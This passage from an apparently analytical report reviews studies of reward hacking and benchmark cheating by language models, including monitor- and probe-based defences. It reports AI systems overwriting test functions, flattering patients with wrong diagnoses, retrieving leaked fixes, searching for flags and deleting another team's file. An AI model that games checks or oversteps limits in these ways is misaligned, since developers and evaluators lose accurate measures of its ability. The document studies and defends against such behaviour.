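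The shortcuts in the study also transferred to other settings to a limited extent and spread to models trained on the first model's responses. In several cases, shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned from such responses. A developer who tracked only the usual scores could miss these effects.

### Interpreting a gain under a flawed reward

A higher benchmark score means that more of a model's answers satisfy the scorer. If the scorer is sound and the questions are new, the model has become more reliable at that kind of task, even if the reward was poor. The score cannot show that the reward caused the improvement, because a flawed reward can bring out something the model already knew, and training on tasks with exploitable rewards still includes some useful work.

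For the same reason, evidence that OpenAI's baseline hacked its training tasks would not by itself explain its lower scores. The hacking would also need to have replaced real solutions, as it did in *Countdown-Code*.

Shao and colleagues recommend comparing any new reward with a random one and a format-only one. OpenAI's control with a generic helpfulness reward served a similar purpose for alignment. A run that rewarded the trait conversations at random would be a stricter test. If that model also gained several points on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Pro, the trait rewards would probably not be the cause of the gains.

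## Training experiments that remove exploits and measure ability

Researchers can test whether reward hacking limits a model's ability by training the same model with and without an exploit, then comparing the results on tasks where the exploit doesn't work. Blocking an exploit has raised real performance by five points or more in some experiments, but in the most carefully controlled experiment, replacing weak tests with better ones made almost no difference.

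### Weak tests that wrong programs can pass

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied tests that accept some wrong programs even when the model makes no attempt to cheat. The problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained some models with rewards based on the original tests and others with rewards based on the extra tests alone. The problems (250 in total), settings and amount of computation were the same for all models, so the only difference was which programs earned a reward.

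The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five random seeds for each set of tests and 400 steps of GRPO per run. Before seeing any results, Zhang preregistered the main question and the criteria for answering it. Under those criteria, the weak tests would count as harmful to ability unless the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 points on new problems.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang used extra tests to score both groups of models on 292 held-out problems from MBPP and HumanEval. The models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). A developer watching the training reward would have seen a large advantage for the original tests that did not exist on new problems.

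The result is only somewhat reassuring, because the models improved little under either reward. Their held-out scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A loss of 0.74 points, the top of the confidence interval, would be about a third of what the models gained from training.

About 15% of the programs that passed the original, weaker tests failed the extra ones. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these apparent false positives and found that 47.57% were really wrong (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5), so only about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong. The other failures had causes such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. The stronger tests also rejected some correct programs, which may have cancelled part of the benefit of rejecting wrong ones.

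### Why Zhang sees selection and not learned exploitation

Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. If the models had learned to exploit them, the share of false positives among rewarded programs should have grown. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be noise.

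The models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models on 11 problems that repeatedly produced false positives, and selected the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 problems, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. Checking 16 programs per problem before training also predicted which problems would get the most false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

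On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different from one another, so the models had not settled on a single trick. The programs read as genuine attempts with bugs, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

GRPO helps to explain this. Within a group, a correct program and a wrong one that passes get the same advantage, so training favours false positives only in groups where no correct program passes. These made up about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, which is enough to matter in principle, but false positives did not become more common.

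Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of false positives fell slightly for DeepSeek and stayed level for Llama. The share did not grow in runs of 800 steps either, although the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The Llama results on MBPP alone were too imprecise to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

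One result hints that training on weaker tests does harm. On held-out MBPP problems whose original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained on stronger tests scored 1.60 points higher, compared with 0.03 points higher on the other MBPP problems. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of the gap, and the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

These experiments use small models, short programs and brief training runs. A larger model working in a real codebase has more ways to affect its tests and more time to find them, and Zhang makes no claim about such models.

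### When a model can overwrite its tests

The exploit in Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), *Steering RL Training*, is much more powerful. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. If the model defines its own function with that name, the new version replaces the real one, and any program can pass. The prompt does not mention this.

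Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. In every run with the loophole, the model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of these runs, 79% of responses passed only because the model had replaced the tests with its own. In another 14%, the model solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

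The team compared several ways of stopping this. Most rely on a monitor (a program or model that flags suspected hacks). A penalty subtracts the reward for passing from every flagged response, while screening leaves flagged responses out of the update. The perfect monitor used the real tests, which developers would not have for an exploit they don't know about. The more realistic monitors were a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language model acting as judge.

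The team ran each method three times and measured coding performance on problems without the loophole:

| Method | Hacking | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% after training | Higher than training without the loophole |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% after training | Higher than training without the loophole |
| Monitor with 90% accuracy, penalty | 15% on average; one run learned to hack | Tended to fall as accuracy fell |
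| Probe, penalty | 0%; no run learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | One run learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | Mostly prevented | Much lower than with a perfect monitor |
| Judge, screening | Two runs learned to hack | Much lower than with a perfect monitor |
| Inoculation prompting | Ranged from low to nearly complete | Lowest with the prompt that best prevented hacking |

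Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to exploit the loophole during training, so that the model associates hacking with the instruction, and removes it afterwards. In *Countdown-Code*, penalties and inoculation prompting both kept hacking below 20% on number puzzles, but only the penalties preserved the model's real success rate.

Most surprisingly, blocking hacks with the perfect monitor seemed to make the model better than if the loophole had never existed. The team suggests that even models trained without the loophole may waste effort on something like hacking, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. Chance is a simpler explanation. The significance test averaged three runs and then compared scores problem by problem, so it does not account for variation between runs. A conference abstract on the same benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026),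 describes the best methods only as comparable to training without the loophole.

### Ten runs instead of three

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), by the same team, extended the benchmark to ten runs per method. With a simple penalty from a probe or a judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs. Its real performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Both results were worse than training without the loophole.

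The trained models hacked less and solved more of the test problems when the judge was GLM 5.1 (19.4%) rather than the less capable Qwen3 235B (12.7%). This 6.7-point gain is close to the 7.1 points that separate OpenAI's two models on SWE-bench Pro. Less hacking may not explain the whole gain, because a better judge may also penalise fewer legitimate programs by mistake.

Wong and colleagues explain with a short calculation why an imperfect monitor can fail. A program that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing the tests earns 3 more. Under a 90% accurate monitor, a hack keeps its full 3.5 points one time in ten and falls to 0.5 otherwise:

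0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

If the model solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly penalises one attempt in ten, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points on average. If the model solves only 20%, its average on the training problems at the start, honest work and hacking both earn 0.8. A monitor can therefore keep a model that is already fairly good at the task from learning to hack, but fail to do so for a weaker model.

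As this predicts, easier training problems led to less hacking. On a set where the model initially scored 49%, only 60% of the runs without a monitor learned to hack, compared with all of them on the original set, and those that did began about 70 steps later. Final performance on the same test problems was about four points higher with the easier set, although the model may also have learned more because the problems were easier.

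In a second environment, reducing hacking did not improve ability. Qwen3-4B answered patients' medical questions, and each prompt included the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion, and it learned to agree with patients even when they were wrong. The team cut this behaviour by 23.2 percentage points with a better judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions, and accuracy on questions without a suggestion stayed the same. A similar improvement to the probe cut it by 22.4 points but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

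The medical reward probably did less damage because a correct answer always received twice as much reward as flattery. In the coding environment, a hack received the same reward as a correct program and was far easier to produce. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully stopped hacking there without affecting performance.

### Hacking that returns after the model gives it up

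Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with almost the same coding exploit available. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the start of training, but mostly failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that their own programs could not pass. After about ten steps, they went back to solving the problems. Around step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only print a result. These hacks succeeded and soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

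The researchers suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which still solved fewer, did. The researchers then limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. This is strong evidence that too little honest reward caused the return, because the problems stayed the same and only the amount of reward from correct responses changed.

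To prevent hacking, Wu and Tang looked for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two. None of the sentences were about programming. The result is a direction, *d*, and each response gets a score for how strongly its activity, *h*, points that way:

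s_i = h_i · d

They standardise the scores within each group to get z_i, which is positive when a response looks more like a shortcut than the group's average. The best version of their method, called Advantage Modification, then changes the reward before GRPO calculates the advantages:

new reward = r_i × (1 − α × σ(z_i)) if z_i is above zero, and r_i otherwise

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the penalty's strength. With the main setting of α = 2, a successful hack that earned 3.5 points and scored one standard deviation above average would end up with about −1.6 points, while an honest solution with a below-average score would keep its 3.5. The penalty has to be applied before GRPO's normalisation so that the group's average reflects it.

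The researchers measured hacking with the exploit available and real performance without it. All scores are percentages:

| Training | Phi: hack rate | Phi: LeetCode | Phi: HumanEval | Llama: hack rate | Llama: LeetCode | Llama: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit available, no protection | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |
| Shortcut direction blocked while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 3.0 | 44.5 |
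| Penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 61.2 | 23.6 | 4.3 | 45.1 |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 |
| No exploit in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 |

Advantage Modification recovered about three quarters of the LeetCode performance that Phi-4-mini lost to the exploit and about two thirds of what Llama lost. In a later check on newer models, it raised Qwen3-4B's LeetCode score from 11.5% to 20.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 14.0% to 24.5%, while their hack rates fell from over 75% to below 20%.

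The HumanEval scores are more relevant to the OpenAI result because the models did not train on those problems. Training with the exploit lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 10.9 points and Llama's by 5.5. This is the best evidence so far that exploiting a reward can lower scores on a separate benchmark, at least in programming.

Some of the loss may come from habit rather than missing skill, because a model that keeps trying to rewrite the tests wastes attempts on problems it could have solved. Phi-4-mini still solved 57.3% of HumanEval when it could barely solve any LeetCode problems, so it could still program. The tables omit the untrained models and margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the models lost skill or never gained it.

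The hack rate also does not fully determine performance. A simpler version of the method subtracts a penalty that depends only on the shortcut score. It left Phi-4-mini with a hack rate of 64.8% and a LeetCode score of 4.2%. Blocking the shortcut direction during generation gave a higher hack rate but a higher LeetCode score of 6.1%. A method that prevents hacking can also interfere with useful learning.

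### Limiting the direction of training

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tried to prevent reward hacking without having to detect it. They noticed that a model's parameters keep changing in much the same direction during normal training, but that the direction shifts more when the model learns to hack. Their method therefore restricts training to directions they trust.

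They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record how its parameters change. They then use singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a large table of numbers into its most important patterns, to find the main directions of that change. If U contains the top K directions and Λ weights them by importance, the method replaces each training update G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

This removes any part of the update that lies outside the trusted directions. A smaller K gives more protection but restricts learning more.

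The team tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary training, the model learned to exploit it within about 50 steps. The researchers measured real accuracy with the loophole removed:

| Training method | Highest real accuracy | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
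| Top trusted direction only | 52.2% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
| Top 5 trusted directions | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| Top 10 trusted directions | 54.1% | 53.2% | 51.0% |

At the end of training, accuracy with the method is more than 50 points higher than in the ordinary run. But the ordinary run had reached 50.5% before it collapsed, only 1.7 to 3.6 points below the method's best results. Most of the benefit came from keeping ability the model already had. A developer who tracked real accuracy and stopped the ordinary run at its peak would also have kept most of that ability.

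The method also needs clean examples, which give it information that ordinary training lacks. Restricting the updates may slow all learning, including learning to hack. The runs with 5 or 10 directions stayed free of hacking for only about 200 steps. Deng and colleagues call the work a preliminary study.

### Rewarding correct answers that the checker rejected

A reward that is too strict can also hold a model back. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one. The checker mostly failed on answers that contained ordinary words, unusual formatting or a different notation.

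These mistakes waste training problems under GRPO. Early in training, the checker marked every response wrong on about 50% of the problems, but the model had actually failed every attempt on only about 35%. On the other 15%, it had produced at least one correct answer but learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck answers the checker rejects. This correction raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46, and Gupta and Joshi report that it made each training step about 6% slower. They also note that nobody has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers, so the correction could introduce a new loophole even as it reduces mistaken rejections.

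The gain of 2.6 points is more than ten times the 0.20 points that Zhang found from removing false positives, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Why prevention helps in some cases and not others

The gains below compare real performance with and without each correction. Where a model trained without the exploit, that run is the comparison.

| Experiment | Problem with the reward | Gain from correcting it, in points |
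|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Qwen 1.5B | Tests accept some wrong programs | 0.2 |
| Wong and colleagues, medical questions | Flattery earns half the reward | About 0 |
| Xu and colleagues, mathematics | Checker rejects correct answers | 2.6 |
| Wu and Tang, Llama-3.2-3B | Model can overwrite the tests | 4.9 |
| Wu and Tang, Qwen3-4B | Model can overwrite the tests | 8.6 |
| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini | Model can overwrite the tests | 14.0 |
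| Deng and colleagues, mathematics | Prompts contain a loophole | 1.7 to 3.6 at the peak; over 50 at the end |

Preventing exploits helped most when one trick worked on nearly every problem and earned as much reward as a real solution, because the trick could then replace real solutions. In Zhang's experiment, each wrong program earned reward on only one exercise, and the model could produce it only by trying to solve that exercise. Rewarding these programs therefore still encouraged something close to the intended work.

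In their survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish errors that a model can learn to trigger from less harmful ones that it cannot. The medical experiment complicates this distinction a little, since the model learned to trigger the false reward but its accuracy without the suggestions barely fell. The amount of reward the model gets from the exploit, compared with doing the task as intended, also seems to matter.

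The evidence for this pattern comes from separate studies that also differ in model size, difficulty and length of training. No study has yet kept the model and problems the same and varied only whether the flaw is a weak test or a general exploit. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

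### Attributing a gain of several points

OpenAI's gains of 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 7.1 on SWE-bench Pro are within the range that these experiments produced by blocking an exploit. However, the large gains in the experiments came with large differences in hack rate. Avoiding the exploit raised Phi-4-mini's HumanEval score by 10.9 points, with a difference in hack rate of 97 percentage points, and Llama's by 5.5 points, with a difference of 77. If the effect were proportional, a gain of 7.1 points would need a difference in hack rate of roughly 63 to 99 percentage points.

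The relationship is probably not linear. Under GRPO, the first few exploits in a group reduce a real solution's advantage the most, so a moderate hack rate could do more harm than this estimate implies. Still, OpenAI's baseline would probably have had to exploit a substantial share of its programming tasks, and far more than the trait-trained model did. On one of OpenAI's two measurements on impossible coding tasks, misbehaviour rates differed by only 2.4 points, which makes such a large difference in training less likely, though the gap was bigger on the other measurement.

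If the flaws in OpenAI's training tasks were mostly weak tests like MBPP's, reduced exploitation would explain very little of the gain. Zhang's upper estimate of 0.74 points is about a tenth of the SWE-bench Pro difference. The results could differ for larger models and longer tasks, though.

These experiments provide no evidence for the science result, because they all tested models on the same kind of work the models had trained on.

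The work on rejected answers suggests another way to explain a gain of this size. If trait training taught the model to state its answers more clearly, the checkers in the other 95% of its training may have rejected fewer correct ones. The model would then have learned from problems that gave the baseline no signal. OpenAI could test this explanation with its training records. If it is right, the share of problems with no rewarded response would have fallen while the hack rate stayed the same.

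## Exploits during evaluation and how much of a score they supply

A benchmark score is the sum of *a*, the share of problems that a model passes with real solutions, and *e*, the share that it passes through exploits. If Δ is the difference between two models, then

Δscore = Δa + Δe

A model that cheats less can score lower even if it is more capable. Suppose one model passes 30% of the problems with real solutions and another 10% through exploits, while a second model passes 35% with real solutions and 2% through exploits. The first model scores 40% and the second scores 37%.

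To separate the two parts, researchers either read the records of what the model did or block the exploits and run the test again.

### Retrieved fixes on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is easy to exploit because it uses bugs that programmers have already fixed. The fixes are often on the public web, and some copies of the benchmark also contain them in the project's version history.

Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, had a model audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw each problem and everything Opus did, but not whether the attempt passed. Opus found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost exactly in 57% of the attempts, and took it from the project's history in another 9%. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

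Opus scored 87.1%, so about 55 points came from fixes it retrieved and about 32 from fixes it wrote itself. Jain then removed the project's history and blocked internet access, except to approved sites for installing software. The score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%.

The loss is much smaller than 55 points because a model that looks up a fix may also be able to write one. Let r be the share of exploited passes that the model could have earned honestly. If sealing affects nothing else, it lowers the score by

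loss = (1 − r) × e

With a loss of 14.1 points and *e* at 54.9, r is about 0.74, so Opus could apparently solve around three quarters of the problems on its own where it had looked up the answer. The share of passes that involve an exploit can therefore be much larger than the share that depend on it.

### How sealing changes comparisons between models

Jain also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages. All the models in this table ran at their highest listed effort setting, except Composer 2.5, which has only one entry:

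| Model | Standard score (%) | Sealed score (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard environment and by 6.0 points in the sealed one, where neither model can look up the fixes. Sealing the environment therefore removes about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions.

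Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, beats Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the standard environment but loses to it by 4.5 points in the sealed one. Anyone choosing between them by the standard score would pick the model that was worse at fixing bugs by itself.

Some of the loss may not come from cheating, because a sealed environment also cuts off documentation and other material a programmer would normally use. This probably had little effect on Opus 4.6, which lost only 0.3 points, but newer models may also use the web more for honest purposes.

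The size of the loss also depends on the set-up. Jain's copies of the test environments predate an update that removed later history from the official SWE-bench environments, so retrieval from history should now be rarer. Attempts at hacking increased when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping. The effort setting seems to matter too, since sealing lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 1.1 points at medium effort, compared with 3.4 at the highest setting.

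The results call for some caution because Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest loss in the study, falling from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor had little to gain commercially from publishing that.

### A sudden jump during training

Exploits can also raise the score within a single training run. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% (apparently percentage points) to about 64%. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

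The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. It found that the test environments still contained each project's later history, where the model could read the fix. The same flaw existed in several related benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that traced 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro to the stored project history.

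With the history removed, models looked for the fix on the project's public page. When the team blocked that site, the models tried web archives and software registries. Poolside could not cut off the internet entirely, because some benchmark tasks require downloads and the test software needs access. Telling models not to copy existing solutions reduced the hacking in early tests but did not end it.

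Some cases were open to dispute. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, involved path tracing, a method of rendering images. The model found a similar program on its author's website and used it for ideas without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues argue that this "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright", since relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of software engineering.

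NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a criterion in late 2025 that covers such cases. A solution counts as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator meant to measure, even if the model broke no explicit rule and could not have known better. NIST adds that loopholes disadvantage models that keep to the intended task. The criterion works only if the evaluator has decided whether searching is part of the skill being measured. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model works with normal tools might accept the path-tracing solution, while one who wants to measure unaided programming would reject it. They would then report different values of *e* for the same attempts.

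### Cheating on cybersecurity puzzles

Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, measured cheating across a wider range of models. They tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each puzzle, the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models could search the web, where people have published solutions to many of these puzzles.

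The team checked every attempt with a model, a pattern-matching program and, in unclear cases, a human reviewer. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model being tested searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in its own test environment instead of breaking into the target. Looking up a general hacking technique did not count.

When given no instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 26.1% of attempts passed without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating.

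The team then repeated the test with an instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately. One model's second run was invalid, so the totals below leave it out:

| Model | Passes without the instruction (clean + cheated) | Passes with the instruction (clean + cheated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8 + 11) | 20 (20 + 0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15 + 4) | 17 (17 + 0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2 + 8) | 11 (9 + 2) |
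| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (9 + 1) | 13 (12 + 1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 (7 + 2) | 6 (3 + 3) |
| Total for 21 models | 205 (130 + 75) | 204 (174 + 30) |

The total score hardly changed, but its composition did. Cheated passes fell by 45 and clean ones rose by 44.

A harsher warning threatened automatic failure for cheating. Across all 22 models, clean passes, in which a model solved the puzzle honestly, rose from 132 to 174, but total passes fell from 210 to 185. Judged by total passes alone, the models would seem to have become worse at hacking.

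Counting only clean passes can also understate a model's ability. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed ten puzzles, but only two of GPT-5.4's passes were clean, compared with nine of Gemini's. With the instruction, clean passes rose from two to nine for GPT-5.4 and from eight to twenty for Opus 4.8, so both had apparently cheated on many puzzles they could solve.

Each model attempted each puzzle once under each condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance. The changes for GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models could therefore be noise, but the increase for Opus 4.8 is much too large to be explained that way.

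The 37.1% figure is also a generous estimate of how much cheating contributed to the score, because it includes any pass with a sign of cheating, even if the search found nothing useful. Before the instruction, no rule prohibited searching for solutions, so calling it cheating depends on what the evaluators intended. An earlier audit found cheating in only 3.4% of successful Cybench attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to instructions in other evaluations that may already have discouraged it.

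### Shortcut answers in science and mathematics

A model without access to files or the web can still pass a problem in a way its designer did not intend. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied correct answers that models reached by guessing, by trying many values or by recalling a formula they were supposed to derive. Such an answer counts as a shortcut only if the guess, search or recalled formula replaces the step the problem was designed to test. Trying every possibility is legitimate when the problem calls for it, and so is using an established theorem.

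Researchers at Alibaba collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used 300 solutions labelled by experts to develop a panel of three AI judges. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, so the rates are approximate.

Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. On the competition and expert-level problems, the share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older and weaker model.

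Removing the answers that used shortcuts changes the ranking of some leading models. GPT-5.5 drops from 48.1% of problems correct to 38.0%, below Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which drops from 46.9% to 41.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also overtakes GPT-5.5, but that result is less reliable. Gemini was one of the three judges and could not assess its own work, so both of the other judges had to agree to flag one of its solutions, while any two of the three could flag one of GPT-5.5's.

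The definition of a shortcut is debatable too. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root and tested nearby numbers until it found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But many mathematicians would accept the method, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right.

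The team also tried instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the models decline problems they could not solve rigorously. The effect differed from Dreadnode's. Under the strictest instruction, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%. Shortcuts accounted for 4.8 of those points. The other 3.4 came from solutions the judges considered sound, which fell from 34.7% to 31.3%.

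Differences in problem difficulty probably explain much of the contrast with Dreadnode's result. Opus 4.8 could solve most of the Cybench puzzles it had cheated on, so blocking the cheating turned many exploited passes into real ones. Many of the problems in Ren and colleagues' study were too hard for the models to solve honestly. On the easier competition problems, some versions of the instruction increased the share of sound solutions, for example from 51.9% to 56.2% in mathematics.

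### Differences between developers

Models from different developers now cheat at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often models cheat during ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the model should respect. In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

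The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page with those that InternetUA (2026) reports for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
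| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its behavior. The ranking can also change with the test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests of five earlier models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's three models attempted to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 9.1% and 7.8%.

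These rates do not translate directly into benchmark points. Deleting another team's file does harm but may not raise any score, and a model gains little from cheating on tasks it could have solved anyway. Still, the rates differ so much that exploits could badly distort a comparison between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra on any benchmark that can be exploited.

### The 7.1-point gain on SWE-bench Pro

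OpenAI's baseline scored 23.4% on SWE-bench Pro and its trait-trained model scored 30.5%. The real gain in programming ability was larger than this 7.1-point difference if the trait-trained model exploited the benchmark less than the baseline did, and smaller if it exploited it more.

The examples below show how the real gain would vary. The percentages are hypothetical shares of each model's passes that it could not have earned without an exploit:

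| Baseline's passes that needed an exploit | Trait-trained model's passes that needed an exploit | Real gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.7 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.3 |

Equal shares still inflate the gain, because the same percentage of a higher score is more points.

The first case looks most likely, since the trait-trained model hacked less on several alignment tests. But those tests mostly measured whether a model would game a grader or cheat on impossible tasks, not whether it would look up an existing fix, and a model may do one without the other. Across a range of OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment evaluations.

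The trait training could even have encouraged looking things up, because one of the traits was achieving what the user really wants, and a user who reports a bug would usually be glad to receive an existing fix. Better research skills could also encourage it. In Jain's tests, Opus 4.8 depended on outside access far more than the older Opus 4.6 did.

OpenAI's two models probably retrieved fixes less often than Opus 4.8. Retrieved fixes supplied about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score, more than either OpenAI model scored in total. The OpenAI models may have had no access to the fixes, or may have rarely used that access.

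Jain's results for other GPT models give a rough idea of how large the distortion might be. Sealing lowered those models' scores on SWE-bench Multilingual by between 1.1 and 3.8 points. If it lowered the scores of OpenAI's two models on SWE-bench Pro by amounts within the same range, the real gain would be between 4.4 and 9.8 points. The range could be wider, because Opus 4.8 lost about one and a half times as many points on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Composer 2.5 lost about three times as many.

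The gains also differ from Poolside's case, where only SWE-bench Pro jumped. OpenAI's trait-trained model gained 4.7 points on GPQA Diamond as well, and leaked bug fixes cannot help with science questions. Shortcuts could affect that score, but if the trait training discouraged guessing, soundly reasoned answers probably rose by more than 4.7 points. The science and programming gains may have separate causes, so retrieved fixes could still have contributed to the programming gain.

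The published scores don't show how much programming ability improved, because many combinations of real and exploited passes could have produced them. These include one in which ability hardly changed and one in which it improved by more than 7.1 points.

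## Benchmark noise and the size of a believable gain

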